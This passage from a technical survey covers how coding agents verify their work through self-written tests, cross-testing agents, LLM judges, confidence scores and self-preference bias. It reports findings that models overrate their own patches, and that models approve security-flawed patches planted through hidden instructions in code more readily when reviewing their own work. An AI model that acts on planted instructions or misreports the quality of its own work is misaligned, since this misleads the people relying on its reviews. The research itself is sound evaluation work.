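The researchers also tracked the agent's self-assessed score, meaning how well its programs did on its own tests. On LeetCode, both this score and the real one rose. On the quantum tasks (QiskitHumanEvalSim), the self-assessed score rose too, but the real score rose only three points. On BigCodeBenchHard, the model struggled to write programs that passed even its own tests, and the real score didn't improve. Three other Qwen models also gained on the first two benchmarks but lost 0.7 to 5.8 points on BigCodeBenchHard.

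The examples in the LeetCode descriptions make the tasks harder to misread. The gain on LeetCode is surprisingly large, since ten independent attempts at each task produced a correct program for only 28.6% of the tasks. The model was probably repeating a mistake that an error report makes obvious, such as a wrong assumption about how the tests call the program.

To check whether missing information was the problem, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro add a description of the hidden test, with any examples it contained, to each quantum task. The gain over ten rounds rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. This supports the missing-information explanation, but an agent working alone couldn't use the method because the added text comes from the grader.

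Ambiguity probably does not explain the whole loss. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 hardly improved with their own tests, even on LeetCode, although the descriptions were the same. The loss therefore also depends on how well a model writes tests. The true tests also show the model exactly what the grader will check, including details that even a clear description might leave out.

The agent's tests became neither easier to pass nor more reliable as the rounds went on. The test suites stayed about the same length, and a program that passed its own tests was about as likely to be correct at the end as at the start. On BigCodeBenchHard, the likelihood fell from 41% to 38%. In later rounds, the agent was therefore still repairing programs against equally unreliable tests.

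On SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax M2.7 had up to 250 interactions with each code repository, and the estimated loss was only 5.3 points. Bug reports often describe the desired behaviour in some detail, and the surrounding code contains more clues. But the loss varies widely between benchmarks and models. Menet and colleagues cite an experiment on SWE-bench Live in which information from the true tests raised GPT-5's score from 30% to 75%.

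Revising isn't always better than making several independent attempts and choosing one. With Qwen3-235B and soft MaxPass, which picks the program with the best average score on the self-written tests, the results were:

| | BigCodeBenchHard | QiskitHumanEvalSim | LeetCodeDataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent attempts, best by soft MaxPass | 35.4% | 63.2% | 25.1% |
| Ten rounds of revision, last program | 33.1% | 56.2% | 72.1% |
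| Ten rounds of revision, best by soft MaxPass | 36.2% | 60.8% | 73.4% |

Revision did far better than independent attempts on LeetCode but worse on the quantum tasks. Submitting the last program was never the best option, so an agent that revises should keep its earlier versions and choose among them.

### Using disagreement to decide when to ask

An agent without a grader can't compare its score with what the true tests would have achieved. It can estimate Δ from its own revisions instead. In the example with the empty list, two independent picks behave alike with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is also the probability that one pick is right. So:

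Δ = 1 − P(two picks behave alike)

This works only if the model's guesses have the same distribution as what users want. The agent must also have learned what it can from running code, so Menet and colleagues compared only the last three revisions of each program. On BigCodeBenchHard, two of these revisions behaved alike 72.9% of the time, which gives an estimated loss of 27.1 points. The loss measured with the true tests was 30.7 points. On the quantum tasks, the estimated loss was 11.7 points and the measured loss was 16.1.

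LeetCode was left out because the programs were still improving after ten rounds. Their late revisions behaved alike 88.9% of the time, which would have suggested a loss of 11.1 points, but the measured loss was about zero. This method can also underestimate the loss, because revisions that share a misreading agree with one another. That may be why both published estimates are too low, especially since each revision builds on summaries of the earlier ones.

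Menet and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask the user for clarification when the estimate passes a chosen threshold, but they didn't test this. The estimates above are averages over a whole benchmark, and an estimate for a single task, based on three revisions of one program, would be much less reliable.

Experiments in *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) show that differences between sampled programs are, on their own, a poor reason to ask a clarifying question. The paper tested ClarifyGPT, an earlier method that writes questions when sampled programs behave differently. The test used 419 programming tasks with missing requirements and 80 complete ones, with up to five questions per task. Averaged over four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 16.6% of ClarifyGPT's questions matched a missing requirement that it hadn't already asked about. Programs can also behave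 differently because one has a bug, even when the task description is clear.

CONTRA instead starts by having the model list possible questions, each with two plausible answers. The model drops questions that are irrelevant or already answered in the description. For each remaining question, it writes three programs per answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An answer's output for an input counts only if at least two of its three programs agree on it. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.

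With this method, 45.4% of the questions matched a missing requirement, and they covered 38.0% of the missing requirements, compared with 28.3% for ClarifyGPT. The agent still missed most of what it needed to know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found, however, that performance on underspecified software tasks often levels off or falls as the number of questions grows. Its trained questioner matched GPT-5's result of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

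### Tests that the repairing agent cannot change

When the same agent writes the patch and the tests, one oversight can affect both. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two agents. A test agent writes a test from the bug report and the original code, without seeing the patch. The system accepts the test only if it fails on the original code, and then freezes it. A repair agent, which can't edit the test, writes a patch and may revise it up to five times in response to the test results.

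They kept the repair agent the same, a small Qwen model (Qwen-3.5-35B), and changed only the source of the tests. A test was valid if it failed on the original code and passed after the true fix. The results on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| The Qwen model after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
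| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's true tests | | 69.4% |

Feedback from the untrained model's tests was worse than no feedback, even though a separate agent wrote them. The repair agent can't weaken tests that another agent controls, but both agents can still misread the report in the same way. Training the test-writing agent helped considerably, and when Tao and colleagues also trained the repair agent, the pair solved 72.6% of the tasks. The training used true fixes and graded patches from other tasks, so it relied on grading done in advance.

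Revising its work using its own tests raised GPT-5.6's score on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%, while using the benchmark's true tests raised it to 89.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, its own tests raised the score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the true tests raised it to 73.4%. One likely reason is that each set of generated tests focuses on one behaviour, and Pro tasks check more behaviours than Verified tasks do. The median Pro task has three tests that the fix must make pass, compared with one for Verified. Some of the difference may also come from the flawed Pro tasks that OpenAI identified, because their true tests can reveal requirements that the task description leaves out.

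Agents that decide for themselves when to test seem to use tests more to inspect values than to check them. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined runs on SWE-bench Verified. For all five models that wrote enough test files to compare, the files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one. On solved tasks where it wrote test files, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20 prints and five checks. A printed value helps the agent see what the code does, but the agent still has to judge whether the value is right.

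The researchers then changed the instructions for four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of solved tasks changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks either way, although 27 tasks went from unsolved to solved and 27 others went from solved to unsolved. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks when the instructions discouraged test files. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests and short checks of their own, so these results don't show that running code is useless.

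### Four agents that test one another's patches

Several programs and tests provide more evidence about what to revise than one of each. *CoSPlay* runs every program on every self-written test and revises both after looking at the whole table:

1. It replaces programs that fail every test.
2. It rewrites the test that the fewest programs pass, not counting tests that none pass, because that test may share a mistake with those few programs.
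3. It takes the test that the most programs pass, short of all of them, and uses it to repair the programs that fail.
4. It replaces tests that every program passes or every program fails, since they can't separate good programs from bad ones.

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, the share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%, and the share of problems solved by the chosen program rose from 22.1% to 33.2%. Revision is only part of the reason the tests improved. *CoSPlay* also discards a new test unless repeated attempts to work out its expected output mostly agree. Step 3 can also introduce errors. If most programs share a mistake, the most popular test may contain it too, and the agent will then change the correct programs to match that test.

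*TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to bugs in real software. Four agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4, each write a test that should reproduce the bug and a patch that should fix it. The system runs all four tests on all four patches. Each agent learns how its test did on every patch and how its patch did on every test, but doesn't see the other agents' reasoning. It then revises its work, for three rounds in total.

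Here is an invented table for one bug:

| | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C | Patch D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Test B | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Test C | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Test D | pass | fail | fail | pass |

If agent B saw only that its patch failed its own test, it couldn't tell which of the two to change. The full row for test B shows that every patch fails it, so the test is probably too strict. Agent C's patch passes agent C's test, so from that result alone agent C would see no reason to revise anything. The column for patch C shows that it fails the other three tests. Its failures on tests A and D are better evidence that the patch is wrong than its failure on test B, which every patch fails.

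After the last round, the system chooses one test by vote. It first removes tests that pass on the original code, because they don't detect the bug. It then picks the test that passes on the most patches. For example, if test C passes on the original code, the system removes it and chooses test A, which passes on three patches.

Gokul and colleagues scored the tests on 433 tasks from SWT-bench Verified:

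| | Random pick | Oracle selection from four |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that write only a test | 71.3% | |
| Agents that write a test and a patch | 77.4% | 88.7% |
| After one round of shared results | 84.1% | 88.7% |
| After three rounds | 84.4% | 89.2% |

The final vote reached 86.4%. Writing a patch as well as a test added six points before the agents shared any results, perhaps because working out the fix helps an agent see what to test. Sharing results then added seven points to a random pick but almost nothing to oracle selection. This means that sharing mostly helped more agents write a valid test for tasks that at least one could already do, and rarely helped them solve a task that all four had failed. The vote gained two of the 4.8 points that remained between a random pick and oracle selection.

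The benchmark counts a test as correct if it fails on the original code and passes on the true fix, which suits this voting rule. A test that accepts nearly every patch can meet that standard and also win the vote, so a high score doesn't show that the chosen tests would reject bad patches.

The gains were much smaller for the patches. On the same tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a randomly chosen patch solved 57.8% at first and 59.8% after three rounds, while oracle selection fell from 68.4% to 67.9%. The agents had no command line, which partly explains why they started about seven points below a standard agent on the same tasks. Gokul and colleagues expect similar gains with better tools, but they didn't test this.

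By their count, the full method costs twelve times as much as a single agent. Stopping after the first round would cut that cost by two thirds and lower the SWT-bench score by only 0.3 points.

They also compared shared results with feedback from each agent's own test and patch, using the same amount of computation on 42 tasks. With only their own results, the agents reached 64.9% in the second round and fell to 63.1% in the third. With shared results, they rose from 58.3% at the start to 66.7%. The final difference is six tests out of 168, which is weak evidence that agents stop improving when they use only their own feedback. All the results for this method come from single runs with one 2025 model on Python projects. Four copies of the same model are also likely to share blind spots, which would not show up in the table.

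### Admitting only tests that seem reliable

ExeCRE, Dong and colleagues' method for estimating programs' error rates from their outputs, uses those estimates to decide whether the agent should use generated tests to revise its work. For each problem, the model writes ten brute-force programs, which try every possibility. They are too slow for large inputs but easier to get right. If the program estimated to be most reliable scores at least 0.95, ExeCRE runs it on small inputs and uses its outputs as the expected answers for up to about 2,000 tests, so the model doesn't have to work out the answers itself. If no program reaches the threshold, the agent revises its work using only the public tests that come with the problem.

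The estimates can succeed where a vote fails. Suppose a coupon requires a subtotal of at least 25 and at least three items. Three programs apply this rule correctly, two require more than 25, and two require more than three items. With a subtotal of exactly 25 and exactly three items, all four faulty programs reject the coupon, so the majority vote is wrong. But the two kinds of faulty program give different results on other inputs, and ExeCRE uses this to give the three correct programs a much higher score.

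GPT-5.2 solved 62.7% of 182 LiveCodeBench problems in a single attempt and 72.8% with ExeCRE. TextGrad, a method in which the model criticizes and revises its own program, reached 69.9%. TextGrad criticized correct programs on an average of 113 problems, about as many as GPT-5.2 had solved at the first attempt. ExeCRE reduced this to 14. GPT-5.2 may have seen these problems in training, but two older models whose training data predates the problems showed the same pattern, with smaller gains over TextGrad of 1.0 and 1.6 points.

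Some wrong programs still pass the threshold. With GPT-5.2, 88.5% of the programs that ExeCRE accepted were correct, so about one in nine would have produced unreliable tests. With DeepSeek-V3.2, no program passed the threshold on almost half of the problems, and the agent had to rely on the public tests. An agent whose task came without examples would have had no tests to use.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether ExeCRE accepts wrong programs more often when they share a mistake. When all the wrong programs for a problem behaved identically, it accepted a wrong one 10.2% of the time, about as often as when they behaved differently. But in those cases, an average of only 1.9 of the ten programs were wrong. The check also left out problems on which all ten were wrong, so it doesn't show what happens when most or all of the programs misread the problem in the same way.

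## Asking a model whether the work is right

An agent can also check its work without running anything, by asking a model whether the work is right. This is the only practical check before some actions, such as issuing a refund or sending an email, because the agent can't try them out first. The model may be the agent's own or a different one. It can give a confidence level, such as 85%, or a yes-or-no verdict. It can also compare several candidates and choose the best.

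A model's token probabilities give a more precise answer than the word it writes. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a model reads a program and the question "Is this correct?", then gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2. Dividing the probability of "yes" by the total for both words gives the program a score of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If another program gets 0.45 and 0.35, its score is 0.56. The model would write "yes" for both programs, but the scores rank the first above the second.

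The same idea works for ratings. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks on a 20-level scale. They report that ordinary written ratings end in a tie 27% of the time. Their method averages all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Suppose the most likely rating for two attempts is 15, with a probability of 0.6. If the remaining probability is on 19 for the first attempt and on 10 for the second, the averages are 16.6 and 13. Averaging over 20 ratings instead of using only the most likely one raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%.

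With any of these methods, the model can notice only what it can work out by reading. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. In one attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the other, it never made this comparison on the real database, and the model checking the work noticed the omission. If the agent had skipped the comparison in both attempts, reading alone might not have shown which query was correct.

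### Stated confidence on finished patches

A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, but it is a poor guide on hard coding tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. After each attempt, a fresh agent running the same model read the patch and the changed code, then estimated the probability that the patch was correct. Another agent estimated the probability of success before the work began, using only the task and the original code.

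| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after searching for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too optimistic. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, which may explain part of this. But the models' estimates exceeded the results by 34 to 55 points, so some of the gap would remain even if every broken task had rejected a correct patch.

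The low AUROCs are a more serious problem than the optimism. If GPT-5.2-Codex subtracted 38 points from every estimate, its average would be right, but it would be no better at telling correct patches from wrong ones. Newer models solve many more of these tasks, so an average estimate of 73% might no longer be too high, but that wouldn't improve the AUROCs.

Reading the patch didn't improve the ranking and may have made it worse, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task difficult. One failed patch added a missing field to a list of fields to fetch, and the reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

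Searching for bugs lowered the estimates of all three models, but it helped only two of them separate correct patches from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points on correct patches and 16 points on wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro by 5 and 18. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates almost equally, by 11 and 12 points. These differences could be due to chance. The search raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

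### Scoring an agent's actions with another model

Companies that offer the leading models usually hide their token probabilities, so an operator can't get them from the agent itself. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, get around this by running an open model alongside the agent. This scorer receives the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and proposed action, and supplies its own probabilities. It is usually a small model, such as Qwen3-32B, and needs no extra training.

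One of its scores, called the verdict, is the probability of "yes" described above. The other scores cover parts of the action. One of these, called teacher forcing, is the probability the scorer assigns to each value the agent entered. If a customer asks for a refund on order 4417 but the agent enters 4471, the wrong order number should score low.

Some values are probable whatever the customer asks for. Another score, request-PMI (pointwise mutual information), corrects for this:

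request-PMI = log P(value | full context) − log P(value | context without the request)

If the currency "USD" has a probability of 0.9 with or without the customer's message, it scores 0, because the message provides no evidence for it. If order number 4417 has a probability of 0.8 with the message and 0.0001 without it, it scores about 9. The last score, tool-choice competition, tests whether the scorer would rate a different tool higher.

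Zhao and colleagues tested five agents, whose names they withhold. On 139 LiveCodeBench solutions by one agent, the agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.598, not much better than guessing, while an outside model's verdict had an AUROC of 0.825. The outside model was a large open model from a different family, not one of the small scorers. The labels came from public tests, so some solutions counted as correct may have been wrong.

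That comparison changes both the model and the way it answers. Zhao and colleagues tested both ways of answering on the same model, Qwen3-32B, with the same content in the prompt. The verdict probability gave a higher AUROC than a written confidence from 0 to 100, by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets and by 0.02 on the sixth. Much of the gain can therefore come from using the probability instead of a written confidence, without a stronger model.

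The advantage over the agent's own stated confidence is often much smaller than on LiveCodeBench. Across five other datasets with 2,439 actions in total, the small scorer's verdict was ahead by an average of only 0.022. The best score also depended on the kind of error. These are the AUROCs for one agent:

| Dataset and main source of error | Agent's stated confidence | Outside verdict | Best specialized score |
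|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, whole sequences of actions | 0.788 | 0.894 | |
| NESTFUL, values in linked function calls | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.643 (teacher forcing) |
| BFCL, a required value is missing | 0.528 | 0.517 | 0.573 (teacher forcing) |
| BFCL, choice of function | 0.624 | 0.592 | 0.681 (tool-choice competition) |

An operator rarely knows in advance which kind of error to expect. Across six settings, combining the verdict with teacher forcing always scored within 0.019 of the best available score, while using either one alone could score 0.17 or more below it.

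But when the correct call needs an unusual value, teacher forcing may score a common but wrong value as more probable. The operator then has to reverse the score, and needs labeled examples to learn when to do so. The scorer needs no training, but a combined score still relies on some grading done in advance.

Even an imperfect score can help an operator decide which actions to send to a person. On xLAM, a set of function-calling tasks, 36.7% of all calls were correct, compared with 52.4% of the half with the highest verdict scores. An operator who accepted only that half would have to review or reject the rest, and nearly half of the accepted calls would still be wrong.

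Zhao and colleagues also tried showing the score to the agent after each step, so that it could change its next action. On 193 command-line tasks, this raised the success rate from 39.9% to 51.8%. Showing random numbers instead raised it to 44.0%, a gain small enough to be chance. On AppWorld, the real scores raised the success rate from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers raised it to 72.7%.

The difference may depend on whether errors are visible. Failed steps on AppWorld mostly produce error messages, so the agent already has the information it needs, and any number may be enough to make it recheck its work. In a set of published runs on the command-line tasks, half of the wrong steps produced normal-looking output with no error message. Without the random numbers, both experiments would have seemed to show that the scores were informative.

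### When an agent repeats the same call

An operator who can't see token probabilities could run the agent several times and measure how often it proposes the same action. Zhao and colleagues tested this on xLAM with five samples per call. For two agents from one leading closed model family, 94% to 96% of the resampled calls were identical. For these agents, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62, while the outside scores reached 0.72 to 0.77.

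Repetition limits how much agreement can reveal. Take 100 invented calls, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong. The samples are unanimous for 95 of them and split for five. In the best case for this method, all five split calls are wrong. Each split call then ranks below every correct one, but the other 25 wrong calls tie with all the correct ones. Since a tie counts as half, the result is:

AUROC = (5 × 1 + 25 × 0.5) / 30 = 0.58

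Ranking the split calls more accurately can't improve this, and the agreement score gives no information about the unanimous calls. An outside model can still distinguish among the unanimous calls, where teacher forcing had an AUROC of 0.72.

Agreement worked much better for agents whose samples varied more. For two sizes of one open model, it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81, and no outside score clearly beat it. Across the five agents, the correlation between how often the samples were unanimous and how well agreement predicted correctness was −0.96. An operator could therefore resample a few dozen calls first to see whether agreement is worth measuring. Taking five samples also means running the agent's own model five times, while the outside scorer only has to read the call once or twice.

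For programs, the result depended on how Zhao and colleagues measured agreement. When they grouped programs by their results on public tests, agreement had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84 on two sets of contest problems. When they compared the text of the programs, the AUROC was 0.52 to 0.64 across three code datasets. On LiveCodeBench, the outside verdict had an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.623 for agreement on text.

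They argue that the higher figures depend on tests that the outside scorer isn't given. That is a fair objection, but they didn't test voting on self-generated inputs, as DiffCodeGen and SemanticVote do. Their results therefore don't show that an outside verdict is better than voting on behaviour.

### Errors with no action to score

Outside scoring failed on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, because most errors there are omissions. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel one order and change the address on another. The agent cancels the order correctly, then ends the conversation without changing the address. Every call it made was right, so a method that scores calls one at a time has nothing to flag.

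The benchmark also has no labels showing whether each call was correct, so Zhao and colleagues report no AUROC for single calls. Scores for 149 whole conversations had an AUROC of 0.679. In the half with the highest scores, the agent completed 86.7% of the tasks, compared with 77.2% overall. The scores therefore contained some information, but they couldn't show which step was missing. To find an omission, a checker has to start from the request and list what the agent should have done.

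### Comparing candidates side by side

An agent with several candidate solutions can ask the model to compare them instead of judging each one separately. *V1* (2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and eight candidate patches for each of the 300 software bugs in SWE-bench Lite. Taking the first patch fixed 26.3% of the bugs, scoring each patch separately fixed 28.3%, and comparing patches in pairs fixed 33.3%.

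Comparing solutions can reveal a mistake that a model misses when it reads only one. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a mathematics contest. The problem asks for the smallest possible value of xyz, where x, y and z are positive numbers that satisfy three equations. The correct answer is 1/576, but many of the solutions assume that all three numbers are greater than 1 and get 576.

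GPT-OSS-20B produced 128 solutions to one problem. Of these, 45 gave the correct answer and 67 gave 576, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer. When the model rated one of the wrong solutions alone 20 times, it gave the solution 10 out of 10 in 19 of them. When it rated the same solution 20 times in random groups of four, it gave the solution a 1 or 2 in 17 of them. In one group, three solutions gave 576 and the fourth gave 1/576. The model checked whether the numbers had to be greater than 1, found that they didn't, and gave only the fourth solution a high rating.

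*VeriHarness* (2026) offers a similar explanation of why a model can usefully check its own work. Comparing different candidates reveals competing interpretations that may never come up in a single attempt, and the checker can concentrate on which one is right. But if every candidate makes the same assumption, the comparison won't reveal it.

Buvanesh and colleagues turned these group ratings into a method called SCORPIO. It divides the candidates into random groups of four, has the model rate the candidates in each group, repeats this with new groups, and picks the candidate with the highest average rating. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO beat the strongest alternative by 2 to 7 points. On LiveCodeBench, it did about as well as pairwise comparison and separate ratings. Larger groups allow more ratings with the same amount of compute, but groups of eight increased systematic errors on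 LiveCodeBench.

### Why repeated judgments stop helping

Like adding votes, averaging more ratings makes the result more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Let p be the probability that a model ranks a particular wrong candidate above a particular correct one. Buvanesh and colleagues divide this error into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias, which measures systematic error. The second is the variance, which measures how much the ranking changes from one evaluation to the next. If p is 0.7, the squared bias is 0.49 and the variance is 0.21.

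Suppose the model misranks one pair of candidates 30% of the time and another 70% of the time, for an average error of 50%. With enough ratings averaged, it will almost always rank the first pair correctly and the second incorrectly. The average error is still 50%, but the variance is close to zero. Repetition helps only with pairs whose correct candidate has the higher average rating.

In the experiments with SCORPIO, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error after 20 rounds. Extrapolating the trend, Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that this share would eventually reach 91% to 99%. Across six combinations of model and benchmark, the method's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below oracle selection from 128 candidates.

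Sampling more candidates can widen the gap between a model's choice and oracle selection. With GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, V1's gap grew from about 5 points to 11 as the number of candidates rose from eight to 128. Stronger models also have this gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing among eight of its own attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, levelled off nine points below oracle selection. On version 4 of the benchmark, making five attempts instead of one raises the possible score by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1, so better judgments could still raise scores considerably.

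### Do models favor their own work?

Some of this systematic error could come from self-preference, a tendency to rate one's own work too highly. The simplest measure is how often a model prefers its own answer to another model's, but a strong model may do so because its answers are better. Researchers therefore look at cases where the model's own answer is known to be wrong and the other model's is known to be right.

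Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a remaining problem. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. They therefore gave each judge a second comparison, in which another model's wrong answer replaced its own. The difference between the two results is their measure of self-preference:

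self-preference = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

On the Python tasks of MBPP+, for example, Qwen2.5-72B assigned its own wrong programs an average 25.8% probability of being the better choice, compared with about 15.5% for other models' wrong programs. The 10.3-point difference was self-preference, and the remaining 15.5 points or so were ordinary misjudgment.

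They repeated experiments from four earlier studies in this way, three of them from 2025. On average, the correction removed 89.6% of the self-preference found with the original methods. On MBPP+, the 11 judges had seemed to favor their own wrong programs with probabilities of 15% to 50%, but the corrected figures ranged from −0.4 to 10.3 points. Larger models tended to have more self-preference left after the correction. The judges were mostly open models from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

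The medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model ranked its own answers more favorably than outside judges did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so removing an author's name from a patch may not reduce bias much either.

This method controls for the quality of the answer but not for the judge's knowledge. A model that has learned something false about a treatment may rate its own answer highly because the answer matches that error, and it would do the same for another model's answer with the same error.

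### Reviewing a patch in the same conversation

A model may also judge the same patch differently depending on where it appears. A user can paste a patch into a fresh conversation and ask for a rating, or a coding agent can write a patch and then rate it in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements while keeping the patch the same.

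In the main test, on SWE-bench patches, ratings given in a fresh conversation distinguished correct patches from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model gave the rating in its next turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The ratings rose more for wrong patches than for correct ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. Another test used patches with security flaws that the model had introduced because of hidden instructions in the code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the review followed its own work.

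The effect seems to depend on the conversation rather than on whether the model is told who wrote the patch. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch usually changed its average rating by no more than half a point out of ten. The effect was much weaker for patches that another model had written, so a developer who tests a reviewer only on other models' patches could overestimate how well it will review its own. Starting a new conversation reliably helped, but having the model reason more before rating did not.

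The AUROC of 0.99 may not be typical of fresh reviews, though. The reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro experiment also started fresh, and their AUROCs were only 0.51 to 0.58. SWE-bench Pro tasks need larger changes, and the agents that wrote the patches could work through many steps. In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, the model wrote each patch in a single step, which may have left more obvious faults. Leading models may also have seen the true fixes for SWE-bench tasks in training. Starting a new conversation removes one source of bias, but it doesn't improve the reviewer's ability to find bugs.

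### Using a judge from another family

Models in the same family, meaning related models from one developer, such as the Qwen models, may share preferences. If they do, using a different model from the same family as the judge may not be enough to avoid bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that judge text about images, found signs of this. In nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models, the judge favored the other model's output.

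To measure family preference, researchers have to separate it from a model's preference for its own output. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does this by never letting a judge score its own answers, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports self-checking separately from checking within a family. The medical study's family comparison includes each model's judgments of its own output, so it can't show whether related models favor one another.

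An outside judge can choose better candidates than the model that wrote them. Buvanesh and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B write solutions and compared several judges, all using SCORPIO. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.5-4B's own judgments led to a correct program 57.0% of the time, compared with 71.6% for GPT-OSS-20B's. On the mathematics contest, using GPT-OSS-20B as the judge instead of Qwen3.5-4B raised accuracy from 67.6% to 75.0%.

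The improvement probably comes more from GPT-OSS-20B being a stronger model than from it belonging to a different family. Qwen3.5-9B, a stronger model from the same family as the writer, also made better choices on both benchmarks. Gemma-4-E4B, from another family, had about as much ranking bias on LiveCodeBench as Qwen3.5-4B. An operator who can run a stronger judge could also have it write the programs, and the experiment doesn't show which use is better.

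A judge from a different model family can still reach different judgments. Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs of correct and wrong programs. Qwen3.5-4B alone was right on 6.2% of all pairs, and Gemma-4-E4B alone was right on 7.7%. Replacing one judge with the other would therefore gain little, but combining them might help if the operator could tell which to trust when they disagree.

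Agents from different families can also succeed on different tasks. In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) tested coding agents on 199 changes to a software library for numerical computing. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 64.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 58.8%, but 84.4% were passed by at least one of them. Always choosing the better of their two patches would have beaten the better agent by almost 20 percentage points. However, the agents wrote some of the tests used to grade them, and the experiment didn't measure whether either model could recognize the other's correct patches.

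A small comparison of GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro by Kaddour and colleagues suggests that choosing a judge by model family alone is unreliable. With 25 patches in each condition, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini 3 Pro gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and both were too optimistic about both sets, so changing the judge's family didn't remove the overconfidence.

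## What complete systems gain on hard coding benchmarks

Software agents usually work on whole code repositories rather than short programs. A complete system makes several attempts at a task, each of which can take dozens of steps, and then submits one. When such systems choose without access to the right answers, they recover between about a fifth and two fifths of what could be gained by oracle selection, which always picks a correct attempt if there is one.

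### Why patches are hard to compare

An agent can run fifty short programs on the same inputs and count the matching outputs. Comparing two patches is harder because a patch changes how a library behaves and has no single output. The agent first has to decide which functions to call and with what data.

Comparing patches by their text can also mislead. Suppose a library crashes when a file name ends with a space. One patch removes the space in the function that opens the file, and another removes it in the function that reads the user's command. Both fix the reported crash, but they change different lines. A third patch edits the same line as the first and looks almost identical to it, but is wrong because it removes every space in the name, including those in the middle.

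Running patches is slow because each one needs a copy of the repository with the right version of everything the code depends on. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 16,550 repair tasks from GitHub, with an average of 44 tests each. They note that other researchers usually discard many such tasks because the software won't build in an isolated environment.

Generating the attempts takes the larger share of the compute. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) notes that each attempt may need many tool calls, a long context and repeated use of the environment. Mao, Lei and colleagues write in *EGSS* that such systems are hard to use in practice because large pools of attempts take so much compute and there is no reliable way to choose among them.

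*CodeMonkeys*, an early system from January 2025, solved 57.7% of SWE-bench Verified using tests the model wrote itself. The model made many attempts at each bug and wrote a test script alongside each patch. The system then used the tests to vote on the patches and made the final choice in one more run of several steps. TEX, a later method of this kind, has agents test one another's patches.

### Agreement among patches

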